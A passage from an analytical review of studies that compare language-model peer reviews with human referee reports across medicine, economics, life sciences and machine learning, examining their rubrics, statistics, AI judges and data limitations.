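The scores in the human column probably pool all the reviewers of a manuscript. A review needs more than nine comments to score 3 for number of comments, and the human reviewers each made between 1 and 16, so an average of 2.94 would be hard to reach if they were scored separately. The team also reports a single human verdict per manuscript. If the scores are pooled too, each model's review was compared with the combined reviews of, on average, more than two ophthalmologists.

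The models also repeated themselves. GPT-4o mentioned novelty in 75% of its reviews, sample size in 60% and clarity in 50%. Gemini's figures were 70%, 65% and 80% (the abstract pairs these three percentages with different words). These counts alone don't prove much, because Moshirfar and colleagues give no matching counts for the human reviewers. But they add that the models often took these points from the manuscript's own limitations section, so authors would learn nothing new from those comments.

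One respondent to *Attitudes and perceptions toward the use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, an international survey of people who review for medical journals, wrote that chatbot feedback "can be too general".

The verdicts differed even more than the comments:

| Verdict | Human | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 73.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Accept with major revisions | 22.7% | 68.0% | 31.3% |
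| Accept with minor revisions | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.3% |
| Accept | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The tone of GPT-4o's comments was no more help to an editor. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), human comments averaged 0.24 for papers the editor later accepted and −1.05 for those he rejected. GPT-4o's comments averaged −0.06 for the accepted papers and −0.02 for the rejected ones.

Moshirfar and colleagues describe three manuscripts that the models misjudged. Human reviewers rejected a well-written paper because its basic science belonged in another journal, but AI recommended accepting it. This is an unfair test, since nobody had told the models which journal the paper was submitted to. The other two examples are better evidence. AI recommended accepting a paper on a surgical technique that the ophthalmologists thought added cost without a clear benefit, and it praised the format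 of a case report that several human reviewers had criticised for not following the usual one.

### Cardiology: 40 manuscripts and deep research

Zancanaro and colleagues used 40 manuscripts submitted to one cardiology journal, which had accepted 20 and rejected 20. They had 77 human reviews from the first round of peer review. For the AI reviews, they used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in deep research mode, in which a model searches the web and works for several minutes before answering. They don't report the model versions or which model reviewed which manuscript. They asked for a thorough review of each manuscript's methods, data integrity, clinical relevance and quality, by the standards of a high-impact cardiology journal.

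Two investigators then rewrote all the reviews in one format. They removed bullet points, headings such as "Strengths" and stock openings, so that the layout wouldn't reveal which reviews came from a model. Two experienced editors, who didn't know the source, scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven scales:

| Scale | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.90 | 1.44 |
| Balance | 1.88 | 1.42 |
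| Focus | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| Suggestions | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| Comprehension of the manuscript | 1.88 | 1.69 |
| Conclusiveness | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| Politeness | 1.76 | 1.66 |

All the differences except the one for politeness were statistically significant, although the paper's text counts only five.

The AI reviews scored close to the top of every scale. The average and spread of their precision scores are consistent with 37 of the 41 having full marks (one manuscript had two AI reviews), compared with 34 of the 77 human reviews. With so many reviews at the maximum, the scale can't distinguish an adequate review from an excellent one, so the scores wouldn't show whether a few of the human reviews were much better than anything the models wrote.

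The blinding was more careful than in most studies of this kind, but the investigators who rewrote the reviews knew where each one came from and could have unintentionally tidied some more than others. Zancanaro and colleagues also concede that the editors may still have recognised the AI reviews, and they didn't measure how well the two editors agreed.

### What the two rubrics reward

Both teams measured specificity, but they defined it very differently. These are the levels of the scale for detail and specificity in ophthalmology and of the one for precision in cardiology:

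| Score | Ophthalmology | Cardiology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reference to any particular sentence or phrase | Insufficient |
| 1 | "Mentioned a section of the paper, but did not specify line number" | Partial |
| 2 | "Provided specific line numbers, but did not provide feedback" | Sufficient |
| 3 | Line numbers, feedback "and/or references to add to depth of paper" | (no such level) |

The cardiology editors had to judge the "specificity and accuracy of critique" as a whole, whereas the ophthalmology raters mostly had to look for line numbers, which journals often print in manuscript margins for reviewers to cite.

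If a review of the invented blood pressure trial contained only the comment about the 61 patients missing from Table 3, it would probably score 1 on the ophthalmology scale, because it has no line number. A review that said "Line 212: please rephrase this sentence" could score 3. The cardiology editors would presumably have preferred the comment about the missing patients, because it is more precise and more relevant to the paper's main claim.

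GPT-4o and Gemini both averaged exactly 1.00 for detail, and neither gave a line number for any of the 300 manuscripts. So the human reviewers' higher average, 2.35, mostly reflects whether a reviewer cites lines. Moshirfar and colleagues acknowledge that asking for line numbers might have helped. They kept the prompt simple because human reviewers don't normally get detailed instructions either, but human reviewers have usually learned from other reviews to cite lines.

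The other scales also favour different reviewers. The ophthalmology scale gave points for naming published papers, which GPT-4o and Gemini never did. The cardiology scale gave points for balance, politeness and a clear conclusion, which chatbots manage easily and a busy cardiologist may neglect. A short, blunt review would lose points on balance and politeness even if it found a fatal flaw.

The rubrics don't explain the whole conflict, because the ophthalmology scale for critical analysis doesn't depend on line numbers. A review scored 0 if it didn't mention the results or figures, 2 if it gave specific feedback on them, and 3 if it also suggested improvements. The human reviewers averaged 2.81 and Gemini 0.71, so Gemini must have said nothing about the results of many papers, or nothing specific. This is the best evidence in the study that the models' reviews were shallow, even allowing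 for the pooled human scores.

The cardiology reviews may have been better. The models had several minutes, web access and a prompt that listed what to examine. Neither team ran the other's prompt or used the other's rubric, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

Neither rubric properly measures whether a criticism is correct. The cardiology scale combines accuracy and specificity in one score, and Zancanaro and colleagues don't report that the editors checked each criticism against the manuscript. A detailed criticism of a problem that didn't exist could therefore have scored well in both studies.

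### Agreeing with the editor

Zancanaro and colleagues' main measure was agreement with the editor's final decision. They counted every recommendation except rejection, including major revision, as favouring publication.

| Agreement with the final decision | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Each review separately | 28 of 41 (68.3%) | 52 of 77 (67.5%) |
| Each manuscript, by majority of its reviewers | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |
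| Accepted manuscripts only | 15 of 20 (75%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Rejected manuscripts only | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |

The human majority covers only 32 manuscripts because the reviewers of the other eight were evenly split. These were presumably some of the hardest cases, so leaving them out makes the human reviewers look slightly better.

A reviewer who never recommended rejection would have scored 50% here, because the journal had accepted half of the papers. At the three ophthalmology journals, which accept 20–25% of manuscripts, the same reviewer would agree with the editor on only about a quarter of them. GPT-4o and Gemini almost never recommended rejection. The cardiology models were much stricter, recommending rejection in 41% of their reviews and major revision in the rest.

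Zancanaro and colleagues call the AI reviews "non-inferior" to the human ones. To show this, statisticians normally set a limit in advance on how much worse a new method may be, then test whether the shortfall is smaller. The paper gives no such limit, and the sample is too small to test a strict one. The human majority was ahead by about four points, with a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so the model could be clearly worse than human reviewers or clearly better.

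The comparison also has two biases, one against the AI reviews and one in their favor. The editors had read the human reviews before deciding, so those reviews could have influenced the decisions they are now compared with. The AI reviews could not, which makes 67.5% more impressive. But all 40 manuscripts have since been published, including the rejected ones, and the models could search the web. If a paper was already online in the cardiology journal, a model could have learned that the journal had accepted it. Kim and colleagues blocked publishers' websites for this reason. Zancanaro and colleagues don't mention doing so, but they also don't report any sign that a model looked up a decision.

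The rejected papers were later published elsewhere, which also makes it harder to say who was wrong. A reviewer who favoured one of them disagreed with this journal but agreed with the one that published it. The paper might have been sound but unsuitable for this journal, or its authors might have fixed it before it was published.

An AI review and a human review of the same manuscript agreed on whether to reject it 87.2% of the time (kappa 0.73), while two human reviews agreed 80.0% of the time (kappa 0.54). Zancanaro and colleagues take this as a sign that an AI reviewer reduces the noise in peer review. But the models may tend towards the opinion most reviewers would hold, in which case they would also share many of the reviewers' mistakes. The AI and human reviewers each favoured publishing about four in ten of the rejected papers.

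The AI reviews took two to six minutes to generate, while the journal waited a median of 17 days for a human review. Most of that time probably passed before the reviewer started.

### Two more comparisons with human reviews

*Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, describes a larger comparison under way at the medical publisher BMJ Group. The researchers plan to cover 200 submissions to four journals and to ask the manuscripts' authors what they think of both kinds of review. The preliminary results, presented at the Peer Review Congress, cover only five submissions to *The BMJ*.

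Five models reviewed each of the five papers: GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All received the same single prompt, in a private workspace that kept the manuscripts confidential. An experienced editor then rated the 25 AI reviews and 10 human ones with the Review Quality Instrument, a questionnaire from 1999 with eight questions, each answered on a five-point scale. The models did better on three of them:

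| Question | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying strengths and weaknesses | 4.12 | 2.70 |
| Useful comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 | 1.80 |
| Constructiveness | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The largest gap is in presentation, the part of a review that needs the least medical knowledge. Many referees for a leading journal probably skip it because they expect the journal's staff to edit the text.

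The reported P values for these differences are all below 0.005, but they make the evidence look stronger than it is. The statistical test treats the 35 reviews as independent, although they concern only five papers. If the human reviewers of one or two papers happened to be careless, the average rating of the human reviews would fall sharply. Only one editor has rated the reviews so far. Alahdab and colleagues plan to add a second and measure how well the two agree.

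Rajakumar, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) were less positive in *Peer review in the age of artificial intelligence*, a comparison of human and AI review reports in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context. According to *Just Ask the Model*, a paper on using AI to evaluate research, the AI reports covered a narrower range of themes than the human ones and paid less attention to interpretation and originality.

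The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. A review can be constructive, well organised and full of remarks about tables without addressing whether the findings are new or whether the authors have read too much into them. An editor who rates the whole review may well prefer it to a hasty human report, even though a researcher who sorted its comments by theme would notice these omissions.

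### Scores and rankings without comments

In two other medical studies, models only rated papers. These studies test the judgement a reviewer needs to give useful feedback, but they can't show whether an author would get such feedback.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, gave five open models 200 published papers and had them guess how prestigious each paper's journal was, by quartile of a journal ranking. Each quartile supplied 50 papers. The models were Llama 3.3, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a small version of DeepSeek R1, all far weaker than the frontier models of 2026.

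Mistral was correct most often, at 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. Shen and colleagues also counted an answer as a loose match if it was at most one quartile off. Qwen scored 84% by this standard, but a program that always answered "second quartile" would get 75%, since only papers from the fourth quartile would be more than one step away. The models behaved somewhat like that program, as Mistral never chose the bottom quartile in 600 attempts and Llama chose it twice.

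A journal's rank is also a poor guide to the quality of a single article. Shen and colleagues cite a correlation between the two of only about 0.4 in medicine, so even an expert with perfect judgement would have placed many papers in the wrong quartile. More encouragingly, giving each paper a prestigious affiliation, a less prestigious one or none made no statistically significant difference to any model's rankings.

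In neurosurgery, *Comparison of DeepSeek AI and Human Reviewers in Structured Evaluation* (Balasubramanian, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on 11 manuscripts, mostly case reports, submitted to one journal. R1, the journal's editor-in-chief and 154 first-year medical students received the same written instructions and rated the study objective, novelty, design, thoroughness and clarity from 1 to 3. Each student read one paper. R1 sometimes explained its scores, but the team didn't analyse the explanations.

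R1 scored the manuscripts generously, especially for novelty, where it gave them 32 of the 33 available points. The editor gave them 23 and the students 25. According to the paper's table, R1 gave full marks on all five criteria to six of the 11 manuscripts, while the editor did so for two. The text gives R1's figure as 45%, which would be five manuscripts.

The scores for study design were closer, and Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that AI could take over such structured checks while people judge novelty. Their evidence for dividing the work this way is weak. R1 and the editor gave the same score for design on seven of the 11 papers and for novelty on three, but with so few papers and a three-point scale, some of those matches will be due to chance. The editor is also only one expert, and another might have given higher scores.

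The sharpest disagreement was over a report on a patient whose skull flap had dissolved after surgery and whose surgeons replaced it with a plastic implant. R1 gave the report 15 out of 15, while the editor gave it 7, with the lowest possible score for novelty. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models accept authors' claims about what is new. That would be a particular problem with case reports, which are often written because the authors believe few similar cases have been described.

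## What have studies in the life sciences, economics and social science found?

In the medical comparisons, the human reviews came from ordinary journal referees, who are usually unpaid and often in a hurry. A model can compare well with a careless referee without being very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, therefore compared a model with reviewers whom Harvard had paid to help authors improve their drafts. The model did better in every area, although they had expected it to do so only in some.

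### Paid experts against Claude

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, which gives university researchers feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. According to its web page, Harvard IQSS's *rapidPeer*, the service is free for authors and delivers a review in 30 days. Specialists choose a reviewer from another institution, and neither the author nor the reviewer learns the other's name. The service instructs reviewers to read the whole paper, write at least one and a half to two pages, and focus on helping the author revise. Reviewers know that good work may bring them another paid assignment.

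King and Worthington used all 124 eligible drafts submitted from 2019 to 2026 and the 134 human reviews of them (ten drafts had two). Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Former journal editors told the team that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each draft under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymised draft and the guidelines the human reviewers had followed, and had no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written specially for it and searched the web an average of 12.4 times per review.

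The matched condition is the closer comparison with human reviewers, although they could also open supplementary files, and Claude's training data may have included later work on the same topic. The tuned condition is closer to what an author could get from a good tool. Its prompt told Claude to begin with the two or three most important problems and to cite only work it had found in its searches, according to *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. King and Worthington wrote the prompt before any judging and never adjusted it to raise the scores.

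### What GPT-5.5 and three editors preferred

The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so that no company's model judged its own reviews. It chose the better review in each pair, then compared the two in up to seven areas, such as methods and sources, and rated both from 0 to 10. Because the order of the texts can sway AI judges, GPT-5.5 judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

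No human review won against a tuned one. GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review in 132 of the 134 pairs and changed its choice with the order in the other two, as EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports. (One chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Claude won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% of those on figures and tables, and 92% in each of the other three areas. A win rate shows how often a judge prefers one side, but not by how much. The average ratings were 8.7 for Claude and 6.0 for the human reviewers, according to 新智元.

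Claude's lead over human reviewers in the ratings was widest for sources (9.55 against 4.73) and for figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95). Much of the lead on sources came from web search, since Claude won only 62% of those comparisons without it. Many human reviewers had written nothing about figures. They had been asked to be comprehensive, so it's fair to mark them down, but scoring by area rewards a review for covering everything. A reviewer of the blood pressure trial who spent two pages on the 61 missing patients would lose on figures and sources, even if those two pages were what the authors most needed.

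Three former editors of leading journals also each judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing who or what had written them. They picked Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgments, and one editor picked it every time. This makes it much harder to attribute the result to one model's bias toward another model's writing.

Still, the sample is only ten papers. The three editors seem to have judged the same ten pairs, since the paper reports that they agreed with each other 80% of the time. If so, the figures imply that most of them preferred Claude's review for nine of the ten papers. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

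The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other, which 新智元 finds striking. But GPT-5.5 picked Claude's review almost every time, so the 87% only reflects how often the editors preferred that review (26 out of 30 times). A judge that always chose Claude's review without reading anything would have agreed with the editors equally often.

Li objects that the editors couldn't assess the scientific depth of the reviews, because they hadn't studied the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. According to EconoTimes, they hadn't read the manuscripts at all. An editor who doesn't know a paper well can tell whether a comment is clear and sounds plausible, but not whether the paper already includes a requested analysis. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports a related criticism, that the editors were probably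 not specialists in the papers' subjects. No human judge in the study who knew a paper well compared the two reviews of it.

### Did GPT-5.5 simply prefer AI text?

Li also objects that a model judged a model, and that models think alike. King and Worthington had anticipated at least part of this objection and ran many checks. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes the check in the last row of the table, and 新智元 describes the others.

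| Possible explanation for Claude's lead | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's reviews were longer | Keep only the 44 pairs of similar length | Claude won all 44 |
| GPT-5.5 likes the way AI writes | Have Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style, with the same arguments | No human review won, and their average rating went from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| Some of the human reviews were weak | Take the top-rated 40% of human reviews, then the 28 pairs with the closest ratings | No human review won |
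| Claude had seen the published papers in training | Compare ratings of its matched reviews for old and new drafts | 8.2 for drafts up to 2022, 8.1 for those from 2025–26 |
| The result depends on one reviewer and one judge | Let Claude and GPT swap roles in 416 comparisons | AI won more than 90% with either judge |
| GPT-5.5 had not read the papers | Give it the full manuscript | It preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs |

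The rewriting test is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 wasn't mainly rewarding polished AI prose. If it had been, the human reviews should have done better after being rewritten with the same polish, and they didn't.

It can't address the possibility that both models prefer the same kinds of criticism. Suppose both consider a missing robustness check more serious than a dull research question. A human review that concentrates on the dull question would then lose with either model as judge, whatever its style. This worry is realistic because Kim and colleagues found that two models made the same criticism of a paper much more often than two people did. Only the editors' judgments bear on this part of the objection, so the answer to it rests on ten pairs of reviews.

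Erz raises two further problems, which other researchers had found in the paper's appendix. Nearly all the drafts were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a range that includes purely qualitative work. A language model also generated the areas for comparing the reviews, which were not checked against areas chosen by people. The second problem mostly affects the results by area, since GPT-5.5 ranked the reviews overall in a separate step. Erz also credits the team with running many checks, and he has used models to review his own drafts for years.

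### Which reviews were wrong about the paper?

A review can read well and still misdescribe the paper, so King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. For this check they used Claude's matched reviews, not the tuned ones. A model received each claim without its source and marked it as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. For example, a claim that the authors had run no robustness checks would be wrong if Section 5 reported some.

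| | Human reviews | Claude, matched |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of claims | 956 | 1,039 |
| Checks that found the claim wrong | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

According to EconoTimes, the 1,039 checks of Claude's reviews covered 959 distinct claims, so the model checked some more than once. It found a little over one error per human review and fewer than one error for every two Claude reviews. The human rate is surprisingly high, given that the reviewers were well paid and told to read everything.

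The checker seems reliable for this narrow task. 新智元 reports that people rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87, and that in the other three the checker had wrongly faulted Claude. The checker also caught all 258 false claims the team made by changing a few words in true ones. The second test is easy, though, because a reversed sentence contradicts the manuscript more plainly than a subtle misreading does.

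These results seem to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that the best human reviewer was correct more often than any of the three models. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than those models, and the two studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues' specialists judged whether each criticism was right, while King and Worthington counted only claims that the manuscript itself contradicts. King and Worthington's check would therefore miss most criticisms that ignore what is normal in a field, which was the specialists' most frequent complaint about AI reviews. Their result is good evidence that Claude misreads papers less often than paid experts do, but much weaker evidence that its criticisms are sounder.

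A separate check covered the references in the tuned reviews. All 651 cited works with a standard identifier existed. In a sample of 100 citations that the team could assess, 99 were relevant to Claude's point.

King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether authors' revisions made the papers better. None of the checks measures this either, and the study didn't cover editors' decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, is impressed by the results but applies them only to the part of reviewing that helps authors. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, which is a conflict of interest, but a finding that a model can outdo the service's paid reviewers does little to promote the service.

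### Life scientists preferred their human reviewers

In *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026), biologists compared rapidPeer reviews with Claude's, and most of their ratings favoured the human reviews. The authors who praised their rapidPeer reviews had no chance to make this comparison.

The human reviews came from Review Commons, a platform that reviews life-science preprints without deciding whether to publish them. The AI review came from qed version 1.0, which breaks a paper into a tree of claims, marks gaps in the support for each, and suggests either an experiment to fill the gap or more modest wording. The team contacted 408 authors whose papers Review Commons had already reviewed, and 109 of them rated both kinds of feedback from 0 to 5 on seven qualities.

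On average, the authors rated the human feedback as more critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based than the LLM feedback. They rated the two about equally for clarity and politeness. "Insightful" meant showing a deep understanding of the research's goals and relevance, which an author is well placed to judge.

The comparison put the AI at a disadvantage in one respect, because each author compared a single AI review with the combined reports of typically three people. King and Worthington compared Claude with one person at a time. The tool was also an early version, with a training cut-off in October 2024, and the team chose papers whose reviews were not yet public at that point. Claude Opus 4.8 is a much later model.

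The authors knew which review came from the machine, and the claim tree would have made it obvious anyway. Some may have rated it lower because a machine wrote it, while others were pleasantly surprised that a machine could follow their argument. Fewer than a third of those contacted answered any part of the survey, and Lemberger and colleagues treat the results as trends rather than measurements.

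All three researchers also had a stake in the outcome, with interests on both sides of the comparison. Mastboim and Rechavi founded qed, and Lemberger manages Review Commons. The low ratings for qed are easier to believe because two of its founders published them.

Li takes this study as evidence that authors generally prefer human reviews. He concedes that authors may like whichever review asks them to do less, but he considers a long review that misses the core scientific issues far worse. Computer scientists in the AAAI-26 survey rated AI reviews higher on most criteria, which doesn't fit his conclusion well. The AI reviews in that survey came from a newer staged system, and people rated one review at a time instead of comparing one with three.

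### What the authors wanted AI for

Lemberger and colleagues then gave authors nine possible uses of AI review and let each vote for up to three. The 98 people who voted cast 228 votes.

The most popular use of AI, by a clear margin, was checking one's own manuscript before submitting it or posting it as a preprint. The second was helping reviewers cross-check their own reports. There was little support for a fast journal that relied on AI reviews with an editor in charge, or for publishing an AI review of every biology and medicine preprint.

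One voter hoped the tool would warn of "stock critiques (standard, generic, slightly annoying criticisms)" that human reviewers might make. A generic comment, such as a request for a larger sample, has some value for this purpose because a referee may well make it too, and the author can prepare an answer.

The vote shows which uses people put first, not which ones they would reject. Someone happy to submit to an AI-run journal might still have spent all three votes on other uses. The winning option, checking a draft privately, also suits qed's business, since the company sells feedback directly to authors. The result could still be right, because this is the least risky use on the list and authors have no obvious reason to object to it.

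### Ratings and criticisms in economics

A third way to test a model is to compare its assessment of a paper with those of expert reviewers. *Just Ask the Model* (April 2026) did this using reviews from The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes the results. The experts write a critique and rate the paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, where 80 means better than 80% of recent serious research in the area.

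OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro received 45 of these papers as PDFs, with one prompt based on the experts' guidelines and no search tool. It had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving ratings. The team measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the papers in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

For overall quality, GPT-5 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.52, compared with 0.43 between two experts. But the model was compared with the average of about 1.9 experts per paper, and an average is less noisy than one person's rating. The usual correction for this gives

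$$0.517 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.9 \times 0.432}{1.9}} \approx 0.44$$

So the model agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. With so few papers, both figures are very uncertain.

GPT-5 Pro was worse at judging how much papers differed in quality. Its ratings averaged 80.6, against the experts' 74.2, and were bunched together. When experts rated a paper very low or very high, the model usually gave a rating closer to the middle. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which takes the size of these differences into account, was only 0.34 for the model, compared with 0.57 between experts. The claim that GPT-5 Pro matches an expert therefore holds for ranking papers but not for judging how much better one is than another. An author with a seriously flawed draft could be led to think it was average.

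For 14 papers with detailed expert critiques, the team also compared the experts' criticisms with the model's, this time using GPT-5.2 Pro. The model raised nearly all the experts' main concerns on some papers, but on others it missed important ones or raised issues that the experts hadn't. The team lists missed critiques and generic issues among its reasons for not fully automating peer review.

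These findings are tentative because GPT-5.2 Pro also judged which of its own criticisms matched the experts'. It scored each possible match, and an expert's concern counted as covered if a match scored at least 30%, which is a low threshold. The share of the model's criticisms that matched is also hard to interpret, because criticisms that no expert made lower it, even though Kim and colleagues found that most such criticisms were correct. People had begun to check the matches, but the paper reports only that early results were consistent with the model's.

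The Unjournal has also looked at whether authors revise, which King and Worthington did not. Of 57 papers with human evaluations, 16 drew a formal written response, and at least five showed clear evidence of substantive revision. Some of the other authors may have revised later or without saying so. Even so, detailed feedback from paid experts often leads to no visible change in a paper, so a trial of AI feedback would need many papers to detect a difference.

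### Can a model tell whether a finding matters?

Economists often say that a paper must be important as well as sound to get into a top journal. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) tested whether a model's scores for soundness and importance predict what journals publish. GPT-4o rated papers presented at leading finance meetings in 2024 on originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and gave each an overall score. The researchers then checked which papers appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years.

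Papers with an overall score one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published there, an increase of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. The scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not, even after GPT-4o had read a guide for referees that stresses importance. GPT-5's scores followed the same pattern, as did GPT-4o's scores for 41 accounting papers.

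Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important. Their data don't fully support either claim. Only about 18 of the 276 finance papers reached a top journal, so the study could easily have missed a modest link between significance and publication. The meetings had also already selected the papers, presumably in part for being interesting, which left less variation in importance for a model to detect.

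The Unjournal's results are more favourable to models on this point. GPT-5 Pro's ratings for advancing knowledge had a correlation of 0.46 with the experts' average, or about 0.36 after the correction above, compared with only 0.18 between two experts. But agreeing with experts who barely agree with each other is a low standard, and the experts' ratings may predict journals' decisions no better than the model's do.

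A high score that predicts publication doesn't show that GPT-4o checked whether the paper was correct. Careful authors tend to use standard methods, report many checks and write clearly, and a model could give papers high scores for these traits without detecting a mistake in the analysis. An author who wants to know whether a particular regression is wrong needs a comment that identifies the problem, but Lu and colleagues tested only the scores.

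## How far does a result from one venue carry to another?

To compare a model's comments with a referee's, researchers need the manuscript and the referee's report, but most journals keep the report confidential. ICLR posts the reviews of accepted and rejected papers, and the *Nature* journals publish reviews with many of the papers they accept. Most of the evidence on LLM feedback therefore comes from these two sources.

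Researchers who want to cover a wider range of venues and disciplines have little data to work with. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) tested open models as reviewers. The team looked for papers from many venues and disciplines, but several of the public datasets they found covered mostly computational sciences. Wu and colleagues' survey lists three foundational datasets of papers and reviews and describes only one, MOPRD, as multidisciplinary.

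A study "across domains" may still cover only one field. The domains in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) are all areas of AI research, such as reinforcement learning and generative models. These areas do differ, with papers on learning theory averaging 108 formulas, including those in appendices, and papers on datasets and benchmarks averaging 6. But a historian or a chemist can't learn much from the study about their own papers.

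### What public reviews leave out

The *Nature* journals publish reviews only for papers they accept, which can hide a model's failure to tell good papers from bad. Fichtl and colleagues had models score 50 ICLR papers. Llama 4 Scout gave both the accepted and the rejected papers an average of 8.0, while human reviewers gave them 5.2 and 3.7, respectively. The accepted papers alone would have shown that Llama scored higher than the human reviewers, but not that it gave rejected papers the same average.

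Human reviewers also write differently about weak papers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, turned reviews of 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers into concept networks and counted the concepts. Human reviews contained 50% more concepts for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's contained only 5.7% more. Testing GPT-4o only on accepted papers would therefore tend to overstate how well it reviews.

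Researchers can get rejected papers from ICLR or, as the ophthalmology and cardiology teams did, from a journal's editors. Outsiders usually can't check the results of studies that use manuscripts from editors, because those manuscripts are confidential.

A model that reads a revised paper can't find the problems the authors fixed after the referees read it. According to Fichtl and colleagues, ICLR's review site doesn't keep the PDFs that reviewers first saw, and an existing collection of 55,906 ICLR submissions contains revised versions. They therefore downloaded papers after the ICLR 2026 decisions became public but before the revised versions appeared. For journal papers, they used Research Square, a site where authors can post a manuscript when they submit it. Kim and colleagues did the same, and Liang and colleagues used it to check part of their sample.

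Using preprints solves one selection problem but adds another, because it leaves out authors who don't post them. A paper could enter the study by Kim and colleagues only if it had public reviews, a preprint and a scientist from the right subfield to judge the comments. Few papers met all three conditions.

By 2021, fewer than half of *Nature* authors had agreed to publish their reviews. Authors may be more willing to publish favorable reviews, but nobody can test this with public data because it leaves out the reviews that authors kept private.

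Companies train models on public web pages, so a model may have read a paper's reviews before it reviews the paper. The simplest protection is to use papers newer than the model. Fichtl and colleagues used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, which predates the ICLR 2026 reviews. Kim and colleagues couldn't rely on this because they used papers published from January 2020 to October 2025. Blocking publishers' websites doesn't erase what a model learned in training.

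Using new papers for each new model also makes the models harder to compare. If GPT-5 does better on 2026 papers than GPT-4 did on 2022 papers, the difference could be partly due to changes in the papers and their reviewers.

**Other languages.** ICLR and the *Nature* journals publish in English, and no choice of papers within these sources gets around that.

### Five things that change together

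The result of comparing a model with human reviewers depends on at least five factors: the field, the model, the prompt or system, the human reviews used for comparison, and the judge. The table describes the main studies by these factors.

| Study | Field and sample | Model | Prompt or system | Human comparator | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Many sciences, 3,096 papers; machine learning, 1,709 | GPT-4 | One prompt, shortened text | Referees' published reports | GPT-4, matching comments |
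| Fichtl and colleagues | Mostly machine learning, 81 papers | GPT-5, Qwen3-VL, Llama 4 | Different prompts for conference and journal | Referees' published reports | GPT-5.5 for matches, GPT-5 for quality |
| Kim and colleagues | Physical, biological and health sciences, 82 papers | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Agent with code and search, at most five comments | Best and worst of up to three referees | 45 scientists |
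| Biswas and colleagues | AI, 22,977 papers | GPT-5 | Five stages, with code and search | AAAI reviewers | Authors and committee members who answered a survey |
| Moshirfar and colleagues | Ophthalmology, 300 manuscripts | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Two sentences | 705 referee reports | Two team members |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Cardiology, 40 manuscripts | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini (versions not given) | Deep research with a fuller prompt | 77 referee reports | Two editors, blinded |
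| King and Worthington | Mostly quantitative research, 124 drafts | Claude Opus 4.8 | Reviewer guidelines, or a tuned prompt with search | Paid expert reviewers | GPT-5.5 and three former editors |
| Lemberger and colleagues | Life sciences, 109 authors | qed 1.0 | Tree of claims | Typically three referees together | The papers' authors |
| *Just Ask the Model* | Economics and social science, 45 papers | GPT-5 Pro | One prompt, no search | Paid expert evaluators | Correlation of ratings |
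| Wu | Computer architecture, 20 papers | Claude Opus 4.7 | Ten AI reviewers, ranked comments | Human reviews | Overlap of comments |

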